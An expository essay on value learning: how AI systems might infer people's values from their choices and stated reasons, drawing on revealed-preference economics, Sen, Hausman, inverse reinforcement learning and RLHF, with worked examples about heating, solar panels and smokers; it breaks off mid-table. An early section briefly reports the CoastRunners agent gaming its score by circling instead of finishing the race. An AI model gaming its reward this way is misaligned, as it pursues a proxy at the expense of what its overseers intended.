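# Inferring human values from behaviour and from stated reasons

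## What it means to learn someone's values

Value learning means having an AI system infer what people value from data about them, instead of giving it a written specification of what to do. The data are mostly what people do and the reasons they give for doing it. The subject draws on machine learning, the philosophy of action, and economics, where researchers have long inferred people's preferences from their choices. Value learning matters because AI systems that act on people's behalf, such as a program that books a trip or runs the heating, have to make decisions that their users never spelled out. They can make those decisions well only with some information about what the users care about.

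### Why not write the values down

Programmers could in principle write values into a machine as rules instead of having it infer them, but a machine that pursues a written goal hard enough tends to depart from the intended one. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives the example of CoastRunners, a racing game in which researchers trained an artificial agent to get the highest score it could. The agent went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. The score was a proxy for racing well, and a fairly good one for human players. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an online essay on AI safety, argues more generally that even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results, so trying to write down a good one by thinking hard is unlikely to work.

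Human values are also hard to capture in rules. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives as one reason that values are hard to separate from facts. A rule that mentions gender, for example, works only if the system can recognise gender. Researchers who tested several commercial classifiers found that programs with a 1% error rate on white men failed on black women up to 34% of the time. People can also often judge a case correctly without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. And values vary between cultures and situations, so a rule that suits one may not suit another.

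Written guidance is still useful. The AI company Anthropic trains its Claude models on a long document about how they should behave. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot, and make a model harder to manipulate, but they add that rules fail to anticipate every situation. For example, a model might learn always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even where this does the person no good. Such a model might generalise from the rule to a broader habit of protecting itself. An earlier version of the document was a list of standalone principles, and *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company now gives the model its reasons as well as its wishes. So even the people who write specifications put little trust in rules given without reasons. A heating system also has to learn from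 its user whether she would rather have a warm bedroom or a smaller bill, because no general document can contain that information.

*What is ambitious value learning?* describes the most demanding version of value learning, in which a system learns an explicit utility function, a score for every way things might go, from human behaviour and then tries to bring about whatever scores highest. A system that only imitates a person can at best do as well as the person does. If a user is bad at programming her thermostat, a perfect copy of her will be bad at it too, whereas a system that has worked out what she was trying to achieve could do it better than she can. To work that out, the system must somehow tell her aims from her mistakes. Researchers mostly pursue value learning by inferring values from behaviour, writes de Font-Reaulx (2025) in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human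 Values*, yet people care about far more than they can ever show in their actions, so a system has to predict the rest from a limited sample.

### From behaviour to values

People use words like "preference", "reason" and "value" loosely, but much of the argument about value learning depends on distinguishing them. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example of someone who has recently installed solar panels, whom we will call Anna.

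Anna's *behaviour* is everything an observer could record. She reads brochures, phones two installers, signs a contract, and checks the output on her phone every morning for a month. A *choice* is narrower. She makes one when she takes one option from a set, and the set matters as much as the option she takes. If she could have spent the same money on a new kitchen, signing the contract was a choice of panels over kitchen. If the town requires panels on every roof, it was hardly a choice. Observers often cannot see the set. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, warn that a learner which guesses the set wrongly may draw the wrong conclusion about what the person wants.

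A *revealed preference* is a ranking of options that an observer infers from someone's choices. Under the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a person ranks X at least as high as Y if she chooses X from some set that also contains Y. By that rule, Anna ranks panels at least as high as the kitchen. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether such a ranking describes something in her mind or merely summarises her conduct. A *stated preference* is a ranking that she reports when asked, without giving reasons. For example, a surveyor hands her a card listing "panels", "kitchen" and "savings", and she puts panels first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her answer can be treated simply as verbal behaviour or as a report from the one person with privileged access to her mind.

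When the surveyor asks why, Anna answers that the panels cut carbon emissions. That is a *justifying reason*, a consideration that someone offers in favour of an act or judgement. Philosophers also use a stricter term, "normative reason", for a consideration that must actually favour the act, not just favour it in the speaker's opinion. A *motivating reason* is the consideration that moved someone to act. Anna's may have been that the family opposite had put up panels and she did not want hers to be the last roof in the street without them.

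A good reason for an act can differ from the reason that motivates someone to do it, even when the act is a good one. *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a finance minister who taxes sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If she cited obesity in every speech, what she said would be true and would support the tax, but a listener would learn nothing about why she acted. A motivating reason can also be false. Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is that she has been unfaithful, which he believes but which is not true. Someone who recorded that reason would have a false claim about Desdemona but a fairly accurate idea of what Othello cares about.

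Finally, a *value* is what a person, on reflection, considers worth pursuing or respecting, whether or not she acts on it. Anna's solar panels are consistent with her valuing sustainability, economic efficiency, both, or neither, as Liscio and colleagues point out about their own case. She could also value sustainability and have bought the kitchen instead. Knowing her values, and not just what she bought, helps predict her other choices. Liscio and colleagues consider an official designing subsidies for solar panels, who can also use what citizens care about in later decisions because people's value priorities tend to be stable over time. If Anna bought the panels to save money, she will probably drop a green electricity tariff once it costs more than the ordinary one, but if she bought them for the climate, she may well keep it.

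*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* defines "values" differently, as roughly whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection". Under this definition, Anna's worry about the neighbours counts as a value until reflection removes it, so what counts as a value depends largely on what the correction involves.

### What an AI system could be aligned with

Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could be designed to follow, and most of them look attractive mainly because the one before has a flaw. Suppose Anna now has an AI assistant that controls her heating.

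If the assistant follows her *instructions* to keep the bill as low as possible, it turns the heating off in January. King Midas had the same problem when his wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally. Following her *intentions* would be better, because she wants a low bill in a house warm enough to live in. Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work on closing the gap between instructions and intentions, which is hard because understanding what someone means may require a full model of human language and culture. But intentions can be misinformed or harmful, and a very fast system cannot wait for its user to form a new one at every step.

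The assistant could act on Anna's *revealed preferences*, which it would infer from how she sets the thermostat. Data on behaviour are available, and the method lets a system respond in real time. Gabriel's objections are mostly moral. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, for example. They have preferences about how other people should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt to what they have. If Anna grew up in a cold house, she may set the thermostat to 15 degrees because it has never occurred to her to expect more. There is also a practical problem, because emergencies are rare and so provide little behaviour to learn from.

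*Ideal preferences*, the ones she would have if she were rational and informed, would remove many of these errors. But somebody has to decide how to correct what the system observes, and a perfectly informed person may still want to hurt someone. *Interests* are what is objectively good for her, such as health, security and relationships. Gabriel finds more agreement about these than about what counts as rational, but she isn't entitled to everything in her interest, which might include stealing.

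The last target is *values*, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Gabriel prefers this target because moral principles can leave a person free to direct the system within limits, and can cover things the other targets miss, such as the welfare of animals. He concedes that someone must still choose the principles, and that it is unclear who has the right to. He uses "values" more broadly than in Anna's case, where the values are her own, but the difference is smaller than it seems because he also accepts that in practice a system can only align with what people believe about value.

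Gabriel argues that learning from people's existing choices cannot by itself make an AI system ethical, because those people could be mistaken and a dataset cannot determine whose conduct it should include. He is writing about choices, but the point seems to hold for stated reasons too, since people also give bad reasons.

### How a system reads wants off choices

Most technical work starts from a *reward function*, a rule that assigns a number to each situation and action to represent how good someone considers it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the rewards and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), the system instead observes someone's behaviour and looks for the reward function that explains it.

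Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to get past a rug. The candidate reward functions are different mixtures of three concerns: staying off the rug, keeping it clean, and reaching the goal. A person compares two routes to the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug. The robot can now discard every reward function on which crossing the rug is good, but it has learned nothing about the goal, because both routes reach it. If the person demonstrates a route herself, the robot can discard many more reward functions, because she has implicitly rejected every other path, including those that don't reach the goal.

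People slip, so most methods do not treat a choice as proof. They assume *noisy rationality*: people choose better options more often, and their errors are random and not systematic. The usual formula for the chance that a person picks option $c$, if her reward function is $r$, is

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

where the sum runs over all the options she had, and $\beta$ stands for how reliably she picks the better ones. At $\beta = 0$ she chooses at random, and her choices are no evidence of anything. When $\beta$ is very large she practically always takes the best.

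Suppose Anna's assistant is considering two reward functions. On the "comfort" function, turning the heating up on a cold evening scores 2 points more than leaving it alone. On the "thrift" function, it scores 1 point less. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives her an 88% chance of turning it up if comfort is right and a 27% chance if thrift is. If the assistant starts by treating the two as equally likely and then sees her turn the heating up, it should assign comfort a probability of about 77%. Observing more evenings would make the estimate more accurate, provided her errors really are random. If her errors are consistently in one direction, the assistant will mistake them for things she wants.

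Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, rely on much the same calculation. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developers fit a "reward model", which scores answers, so that preferred answers tend to score higher, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) links scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which every item has a hidden strength and the preferences we observe are a noisy reflection of those strengths. With only two options, the formula above reduces to this model, and the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores (a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies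 it as what economists call a binary logit model, a standard model of choice, and adds that the result approximates people's preferences and not the true reward, which nobody observes.

A click on "answer B" is a choice, like Anna's solar contract, and the developers treat it as evidence of what the person wants. The evidence is of mixed quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that annotators work under instructions and time pressure, and may reward an answer for sounding confident even when it is wrong.

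Jeon and colleagues fit speech into the same scheme. They treat an instruction to a robot, such as "Do not go over the water", as a choice from all the things the speaker could have said, and connect it to the routes that comply with it. This works for instructions, but it leaves no obvious place for an explanation the speaker might add about why she wants the robot kept away from the water.

### Learning from reasons

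*Argument-based value learning* is a convenient label for methods that learn values from the reasons people give, accept or reject, as well as from their choices. The name is not settled, and researchers use several others. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, call for "inquiry dialogues". In their example, a travel assistant proposes Dubai or Miami, the user picks Miami, and the assistant asks why. She objects to labour practices in Dubai, and the assistant can use that reason when planning her next trip, even if neither city is an option. Liscio and colleagues write about estimating "value preferences" from motivations. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests asking people whether they prefer A or B in light of a given argument. A talk entitled *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*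 describes a "moral graph", which records broad agreement about which values are wiser in which contexts.

How useful this is depends on when behaviour misleads about values and whether stated reasons are more reliable. Liscio and colleagues give the motivation priority when it conflicts with the choice, arguing that if a choice comes from deliberation about values, those values will show in the reasons the person gives for it. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on the choice having come from such deliberation. Anna may sincerely care about carbon emissions and still have bought the panels because of the house across the road.

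## Preference as choice and preference as judgement

Anna could have signed her solar contract out of concern for the climate or concern about the neighbours, and an observer who has only the contract cannot tell which. One response is to ignore motives and record only what people choose, as the economist Paul Samuelson proposed for the theory of consumer demand in 1938. Economists and philosophers still disagree about whether what is recorded this way should be called "preference". The disagreement matters for AI systems that learn from choices, because their designers have largely adopted the economists' notion.

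### Samuelson's theory

Economists had long explained purchases by utility, which they first thought of as an amount of satisfaction. Because nobody could measure it, most of them worked with preference rankings instead by the 1930s, but nobody could observe those either. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted to drop both and derive the predictions of demand theory from conditions on observable choices alone.

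His main condition is the *weak axiom of revealed preference*. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals a preference for the bundle she bought. She must then never buy the other bundle when she can afford the preferred one. In symbols, suppose she buys bundle $x$ at prices $p$ and a different bundle $y$ at prices $q$, and write $p \cdot x$ for what $x$ costs at prices $p$. The axiom is

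$$\text{if } p \cdot y \le p \cdot x, \text{ then } q \cdot x > q \cdot y$$

or in words, if she could have afforded $y$ when she bought $x$, then $x$ must have been too expensive for her when she bought $y$.

Suppose a loaf of bread costs 1 euro and a cheese costs 2 euros, and a shopper spends 10 euros on four loaves and three cheeses. Two loaves and four cheeses would also have cost 10 euros, so she reveals a preference for the bundle with more bread. A month later, a loaf still costs 1 euro but a cheese costs 3, and she spends 14 euros on two loaves and four cheeses. She has bought more cheese and less bread, even though cheese has become more expensive relative to bread. Her old bundle would have cost 13 euros, so she could have bought it again, and she has violated the axiom by choosing the other one.

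Not every switch of this kind is a violation. If a loaf had gone up to 2 euros and a cheese had come down to 1, her old bundle would have cost 11 euros and the new one, two loaves and four cheeses, would have cost 8. Choosing the new bundle would then not be evidence that she ranks it higher, because she could not have bought the old one for 8 euros.

An economist can run this test on till receipts, without asking the shopper anything. In 1948 Samuelson named the approach and showed that, with two goods, enough purchases would let an economist trace the shopper's indifference curves, the lines that join bundles she ranks equally. With three or more goods the weak axiom is not enough, because a shopper can satisfy it and still rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Hendrik Houthakker added a condition in 1950 that rules out such cycles, and Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to construct a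 utility function from a finite list of purchases. Beck observes that economists who set out to get rid of utility ended up with tools for calculating it. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly infers a reward function from other records of behaviour, but it usually allows for random mistakes, which the weak axiom does not.

A violation does not reveal its cause. The shopper may have been careless, or she may have acquired a taste for cheese. In *Rational Fools*, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977) notes that the passage of time makes inconsistency hard to distinguish from a change of taste. People also like variety, so a single purchase may be the wrong thing to test.

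### Two meanings of "preference"

Samuelson's shopper has a preference only in the sense that her purchases fit a pattern. Most people mean more than that by the word. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call the first view behaviourism and the second mentalism. For a behaviourist, "Anna prefers panels to a kitchen" is shorthand for what she chooses or would choose. For a mentalist, it describes a real state of her mind, which scientists cannot observe directly but can study through its effects, as they do with electrons. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a prominent mentalist, takes a preference to be a comparative judgement that covers everything the person considers relevant. The judgement need not be careful, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

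Someone can be a behaviourist about economics without being one about anything else. As Beck points out, an economist who thinks preferences in economics are only choices can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and be describing her own mind.

The two views differ on what "because she preferred them" means when someone asks why Anna bought the panels. If a preference is a judgement, the answer gives a cause, but if a preference is a choice, it says only that she bought them because she bought them. Sen complained that this makes for a "remarkably mute theory". Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by showing how many separate choices fit one pattern, without citing a cause. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, quotes the economist I. M. D. Little, who wrote in 1949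 that a map of England explains the terrain, even though the map-maker used nothing but the terrain to draw it. This seems right as far as it goes, but a map that shows a driver where a road leads doesn't explain why it was built there.

### Sen's objections

Sen's larger complaint is that the choice reading makes everybody look selfish by definition. An economist who sees someone choose $x$ over $y$ assigns $x$ the higher utility, and then reports that the chooser has maximised her utility. Egoists, altruists and political militants all count as maximising their own utility in this way, as long as they are consistent. Sen had already argued in 1973 that the approach presumes too little, because economists can find out what people want in other ways, such as asking them, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare is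 only one.

Sen distinguishes two motives, *sympathy* and *commitment*, that a record of choices does not separate. If knowing that someone is torturing people makes you ill, and you act to stop it, you act from sympathy, and you will feel better if you succeed. If knowing about it makes you feel no worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, you act from commitment. Economists can fit sympathy into their theory fairly easily by treating other people's welfare as part of your own. Commitment is harder to fit in because it can lead someone to choose an option she knows is worse for her than another available to her. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that the two ultimately differ in the person's reason for acting, not in the welfare she expects.

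Two people could therefore give the same sum to the same charity, one from sympathy and one from commitment, and their bank statements would not show the difference. An assistant acting for them would still need to know it. If the assistant filtered distressing stories out of their news, the sympathetic donor might be grateful, because the stories upset her, but the committed donor would lose the information she needs to do what she thinks is right.

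The title of Sen's "Rational Fools" refers to a person whose single preference ranking is used to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what she ought to do and her actual choices. Sen calls her "a bit of a fool" if she has no use for the distinctions between these things, even if her choices are consistent.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, went further and attacked the idea of consistency itself. A dinner guest would like the last apple in the bowl but takes nothing, because taking it would be rude. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one. Her behaviour is sensible, but it violates the weak axiom because she chooses nothing over an apple in the first case and an apple over nothing in the second.

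In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea. If he had offered her a choice of tea or cocaine, she might have stayed away, because she would have learned something about him from the offer. Sen concludes that nobody can determine whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

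### What the chooser believes

Hausman has long argued more generally that a choice shows a preference only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi this way will predict his later choices badly.

Some people believe that a house warms up faster if they set the thermostat higher, which is false for most heating systems. If Anna believes this and turns the dial to 25 degrees on a cold evening, she may only want to reach 20 quickly. An assistant that assumes she understands her heating will conclude that she wants 25, and will keep her house too hot. It could try to infer her beliefs from her behaviour as well, but for that it would need to know what temperature she wants.

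Hausman also objects that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter's preference about who should hold office usually explains her vote, but no single voter chooses who wins. If preferences were only choices, she would have none about who governs. A behaviourist can appeal instead to what she *would* choose if the decision were hers. Hausman answers that a hypothetical choice is a prediction, not a choice. Anyone who makes that prediction must attribute to her a present disposition to choose one way if she came to believe that she faced the decision, and such a disposition sounds very much like a mental state.

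### The case for the choice reading

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists need some information about beliefs, but considers this a small concession. She thinks they should describe a person's options as that person sees them. On this account, Sam chose something he took for avocado, and the observer was wrong to label it wasabi. Beliefs affect how the options are described, but a preference is still a choice between them.

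Hausman thinks the drawback of Thoma's proposal is more serious than this. Suppose two people walk into the same restaurant, one because she likes it best and the other because he wrongly thinks his favourite is closed. Under the proposal, they have made different choices, but nobody could tell this by watching them.

The choice reading gives economists generality. People choose out of habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and psychologists disagree about how they do it, but an economist who wants to know how much less bread people will buy when the price rises does not have to settle any of this. As the economists Bernheim and Rangel describe it, the usual procedure is to fit a utility function to observed choices and then use it to predict unobserved ones. Researchers have applied the same models to rats and pigeons. Beck answers that a mentalist can have most of this generality too, by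 defining a preference by its role (what produces it and what behaviour it leads to) and leaving open how the brain carries out that role.

Thoma argues, more interestingly, that people mostly lack the mental preferences that mentalists attribute to them. In her example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next. Her flatmate can easily explain this: she prefers the taste of coffee, but on the second day she had an important meeting and wanted to stay calm. To fit both mornings into one consistent ranking, he would have to rank much more specific options, such as coffee on a day with no meeting, when there is plenty left in the tin and she is not in a hurry. She probably has no attitude to an option like that before she chooses. She does have simpler likes and concerns, and these explain her choices. Thoma would therefore treat the ranking as a record of choices, which is useful partly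 because the simpler attitudes can be inferred from it.

Describing the options more specifically also resolves the case of Sen's dinner guest. If her options are "taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one", she can decline the first and accept the second without contradiction. But an economist could make anybody's choices consistent this way. The shopper with the cheeses becomes consistent if a cheese at 3 euros counts as a different good from a cheese at 2 euros, perhaps because she likes to serve her guests something expensive. If every description includes the date and the whole menu, no option appears twice, so nobody can violate the weak axiom. The theory would then fit any behaviour and make no predictions.

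Redescribing the options therefore helps only if something limits which differences count. Thoma holds that the description should cover whatever can affect the person's choices in the situations under study. This proposal can be tested as long as the economist uses the same descriptions from one case to the next. If good manners explain why the guest left the apple, she should also leave the last slice of cake, and taking it would count against that explanation. But an economist who treats being "the last one" as the relevant feature has already guessed that she cares about manners. This makes her choices consistent but concedes most of Sen's point, because the economist needed some idea of her values before he could judge whether she was consistent.

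### Preferences as a target for AI

AI researchers have mostly not followed this debate. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) started from four influential papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 in which values are a central concern. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a fixed list of questions about it. They found that 79% of the papers neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% rely on maximising utility, explicitly or implicitly. Only 9% treat principles as the basis of values.

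These figures may exaggerate how much the whole field relies on preferences. All four starting papers are closely associated with training models on human comparisons, so the papers that cite them were likely to be about preferences. The readers agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper treats values as preferences or as principles, but only 75% of the time on whether it defines values at all.

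*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that preferences are the wrong target. It uses "preferentist" for a group of assumptions that are usually held together: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of everyone. Its central objection is that preferences are not basic, because people construct them from values and reasons, using concepts such as "cruel" or "generous" that both describe and evaluate an act. A ranking records the result of this process but not the values and reasons behind it. The objection applies to both choices and overall judgements, since both are results of the process.

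Another of their objections is that a reward function cannot represent options that a person is unable to rank. It gives every option a single number, so for any two options, either one is better or they are exactly equal. Suppose that Anna cannot decide between a job abroad and staying near her elderly father. If the two were exactly equal for her, an extra 100 euros of salary would make her take the job. It doesn't, so they are not equal, but she does not prefer either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representations that allow for this, for example by giving each option a range instead of a single number.

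Expected utility theory also doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable, since a consistent sadist can satisfy all its axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake negotiate those standards. Such standards give an assistant grounds for refusing a malicious request, which the goal of satisfying preferences does not. But a good assistant presumably also has to find out what its user wants, because a travel assistant could meet every professional standard and still be useless if it sent its user to the wrong city.

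Anna's preferences cover a limited number of familiar options, and to extend them to an unfamiliar one, an assistant needs to know what she saw in the others. A mentalist could object that a preference, on Hausman's definition, already covers everything that matters to the person, including her commitments and her manners. If an assistant had Anna's complete ranking of every way things could go, it could predict her choices without knowing her reasons. But Hausman himself thinks that nobody could form such a ranking.

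The best reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draws on Thoma, who was writing about economics, not AI. Preferences can be good evidence of someone's values without being the target themselves. Thoma's flatmate could work out what she cared about by comparing mornings with and without a meeting, and an assistant could do the same for Anna by looking for situations in which her possible motives would lead to different choices. The solar panels alone do not show which motive she has, but her green electricity tariff is more informative because the neighbours cannot see it. If she keeps it when it costs more than the ordinary one, she is probably not doing it to impress them, though she may just have forgotten to cancel it.

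## How actions come apart from values

If Anna still pays for green electricity only because she forgot to cancel, every monthly payment misleads an observer in the same way, and after a year the observer will be more confident of the wrong conclusion. Many of the ways in which actions fail to express values produce repeated errors like this, which further observation reinforces.

Economists have studied this problem closely in savings decisions. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) distinguish the preferences that fit someone's choices from her "normative preferences", which represent her actual interests. They expect the two to differ most when people choose passively, when the problem is complex, when they have little experience of it, when someone is marketing to them, or when the benefits and drawbacks come at different times. People also value things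 that don't benefit them, so their interests are not quite the same as their values, but these conditions make choices poor evidence of both.

### Mistakes, habits and pressures

Some American workers invest all their retirement savings in their employer's shares, so they could lose both their job and their pension in one bankruptcy. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's shares as less risky than a diversified fund, so many who invest this way are probably cautious people with a mistaken belief rather than people who like risk. They have little chance to learn from experience, because most people retire only once, and they seem to learn little from others. After Enron, WorldCom and Global Crossing went bankrupt and wiped out their employees' savings, workers at other firms did little to reduce their own holdings.

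*Present bias* means giving more weight to what happens now than to anything later. Someone joins a gym in January, fully intending to go, but by March she spends her evenings on the sofa because the effort is immediate and the benefit is months away. An observer who sees only those evenings will infer that she doesn't care about her health. Seeing only her membership contract would lead the observer to infer, perhaps correctly, that she does care, but also to overestimate how often she will go.

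People can act out of *habit or inattention*, without weighing their options. Beshears and colleagues describe four companies that changed how employees joined the retirement plan. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% had joined six months into the job. When the company enrolled them automatically and let them opt out, 86% to 96% were members. An observer would infer from the first set of records that most people care little about saving for old age, and from the second that nearly everybody cares about it, although the employees had the same options in both cases.

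Some of these employees were putting off a decision, and others may have taken the default for advice. *Nudging to donate organs*, which discusses defaults for organ donors, raises the possibility that some people have no preference between the options and go along with what they think the experts recommend. If so, they have no preference yet for an observer to find. Employers can get better evidence by removing the default. At one firm that required new employees to decide within 30 days, enrolment was between the two levels, slightly closer to the level under automatic enrolment.

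A *lack of options or money* misleads observers who don't know about it. The weak axiom of revealed preference allows for a limited budget, but an AI system often has data on the purchase but not the budget. Suppose one of Anna's neighbours rents her house, and her landlord refuses to pay for solar panels. A system that compared the neighbour's roof with Anna's would conclude that the neighbour cares less about the climate, even though she may care more.

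*Social pressure* is harder to judge. A new employee goes drinking with his colleagues every Thursday because his manager notices who goes home, and an app that tracks his location infers that he likes bars. His action clearly doesn't reflect what he values. But Sen's dinner guest, who left the last apple in the bowl, was also responding to what others expected of her, and she may sincerely value good manners. Whether an action taken under social pressure reflects a person's values depends on whether she would endorse the expectation if she thought about it, which her behaviour does not show.

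Marketing can also lead people to make choices that do not reflect their values. Index funds that track the same 500 American companies charge fees that differ by a factor of ten, and differences in customer service do not explain the gap. Investors who pay the higher fees presumably do not prefer to pay more.

### Wants that shrink to fit

The gym member and the tenant could both correct the observer if asked. People whose wants have adjusted to what they can get may not be able to. The philosopher Jon Elster calls such wants *adaptive preferences*. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter that first appeared in 1983, starts from the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some grapes and declares them too sour to eat. If justice consists of satisfying people's wants, keeping the grapes from the fox is not unjust, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he is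 convinced that he can't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him. For the same reason, an observer would be wrong to infer that the fox dislikes grapes.

In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) makes a related argument about poverty and about inequality within families. People who have been deprived for a long time often learn to take pleasure in "small mercies" and limit their desires to what seems feasible. This protects them from constant disappointment, but it also makes their deprivation hard to detect with any measure based on desire or happiness. Other researchers had observed that a typical rural Indian woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or would answer about her family's welfare instead. Some concluded that the idea of personal welfare did not apply to her. Sen replies that this attitude helps to sustain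 an unequal division of food and medical care. Undernourishment harms her whether or not she has a view about it, and Sen considers it a serious error to treat the absence of protest as evidence that there is no inequality.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001) defends a list of central capabilities, things that every person should be able to do or be, even though she acknowledges that many women have not wanted some of them for themselves. She tries to limit the paternalism of this by asking governments to secure the capabilities and let each woman decide whether to use them.

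It is difficult to tell which preferences are adaptive in the objectionable sense. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, compares several accounts. Elster's account is only about how the preference changed. The philosopher Serene Khader's account also requires that the preference be inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, that the person formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and that she would probably not have formed it in better ones. To apply Khader's test, an observer needs a view of what a good life contains and a guess about what the person would have preferred in better conditions, and a record of her choices contains neither.

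*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal determines which ones are. A runner who takes up chess after an injury, and is glad she did, has adapted without deceiving herself. This fits well with the idea that values are what people, on reflection, consider worth pursuing. However, someone who has adapted thoroughly enough may approve of her reduced wants too.

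Researchers also disagree somewhat about how common such adaptation is. Robeyns reports a study by Tania Burchardt of people born in Britain in 1970, which found that earlier deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could stay in full-time education chose to do so. David Clark reviewed the evidence in development studies and found only limited support for the adaptation argument. Robeyns also cites Khader's warning that outsiders may attribute a choice to someone's state of mind when the person lacked options, or may overlook a trade-off. A mother who takes her daughter out of school may value education highly but need the wages more. A system that "corrected" her preference would get her values wrong and be condescending.

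### What a noisily rational learner makes of a smoker

A noisily rational learner has no separate place for any of these causes. It attributes whatever a person does more often to a higher reward, and the rest to chance. With only two options, say smoking and not smoking, the formula for noisy rationality becomes

$$P(\text{smoke}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta g}}$$

where $g$ is how much higher smoking scores than not smoking. In the examples below, the reliability $\beta$ is 1.

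Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that economists and machine-learning researchers arrived at the same formula separately. Economists usually interpret the randomness differently. They assume that the person always picks what is best for her, and that her choices look random because she knows things the observer doesn't. On either interpretation, the method assumes that people are trying to maximise their reward. It can work very well. Researchers used inverse reinforcement learning on 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. The assumption suits route choice because most drivers have no strong temptation to take a route they will regret.

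Smokers often act against their own values. Suppose that a cigarette gives Ruth pleasure worth 3 now and does her harm worth 5 later, but she is present-biased and gives anything later a weight of only 0.4. When she has the packet in her hand, she values the cigarette at $3 - 0.4 \times 5 = 1$. A logistic choice model then gives her a 73% chance of smoking it. A learner that observes her for long enough will find that she smokes about 73% of the time and infer that smoking is worth $+1$ to her. But if she gave the harm its full weight, as she does when she thinks about her life as a whole, she would value the cigarette at $3 - 5 = -2$.

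A system that infers a smoker's values from her behaviour will accurately predict how many cigarettes she smokes next week. If it orders her groceries, it will also keep her supplied with cigarettes, even if she wants to quit. Designers of social media feeds run a similar risk when they treat clicks as evidence of what users want.

Not every smoker wants to quit. Tom also gets pleasure worth 3 from a cigarette, but his risk of illness is lower, so the harm is 2.5. He gives later events a weight of 0.8, so the pull is $3 - 0.8 \times 2.5 = 1$, the same as for Ruth, and he too smokes 73% of the time. But even with the later harm counted at full weight, the cigarette is worth $+0.5$ to him. He has thought about it and would rather smoke. Nobody could tell Tom and Ruth apart by watching them smoke, however long they watched.

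### Choosing a day ahead

We can distinguish Ruth from Tom by having them choose earlier. Suppose each evening they decide whether to have cigarettes in the house the next day, and cannot change their minds. Both the pleasure and the harm are now in the future, so both get the reduced weight. For Ruth, the pull of tomorrow's cigarette is $0.4 \times (3 - 5) = -0.8$, and for Tom it is $0.8 \times (3 - 2.5) = 0.4$. The table also includes the person the noisily rational learner takes them both to be, who has a harm of 2 and no present bias.

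| | Later harm | Weight on later events | Smokes when choosing now | Smokes when choosing a day ahead | Value at full weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 0.4 | 73% | 31% | −2 |
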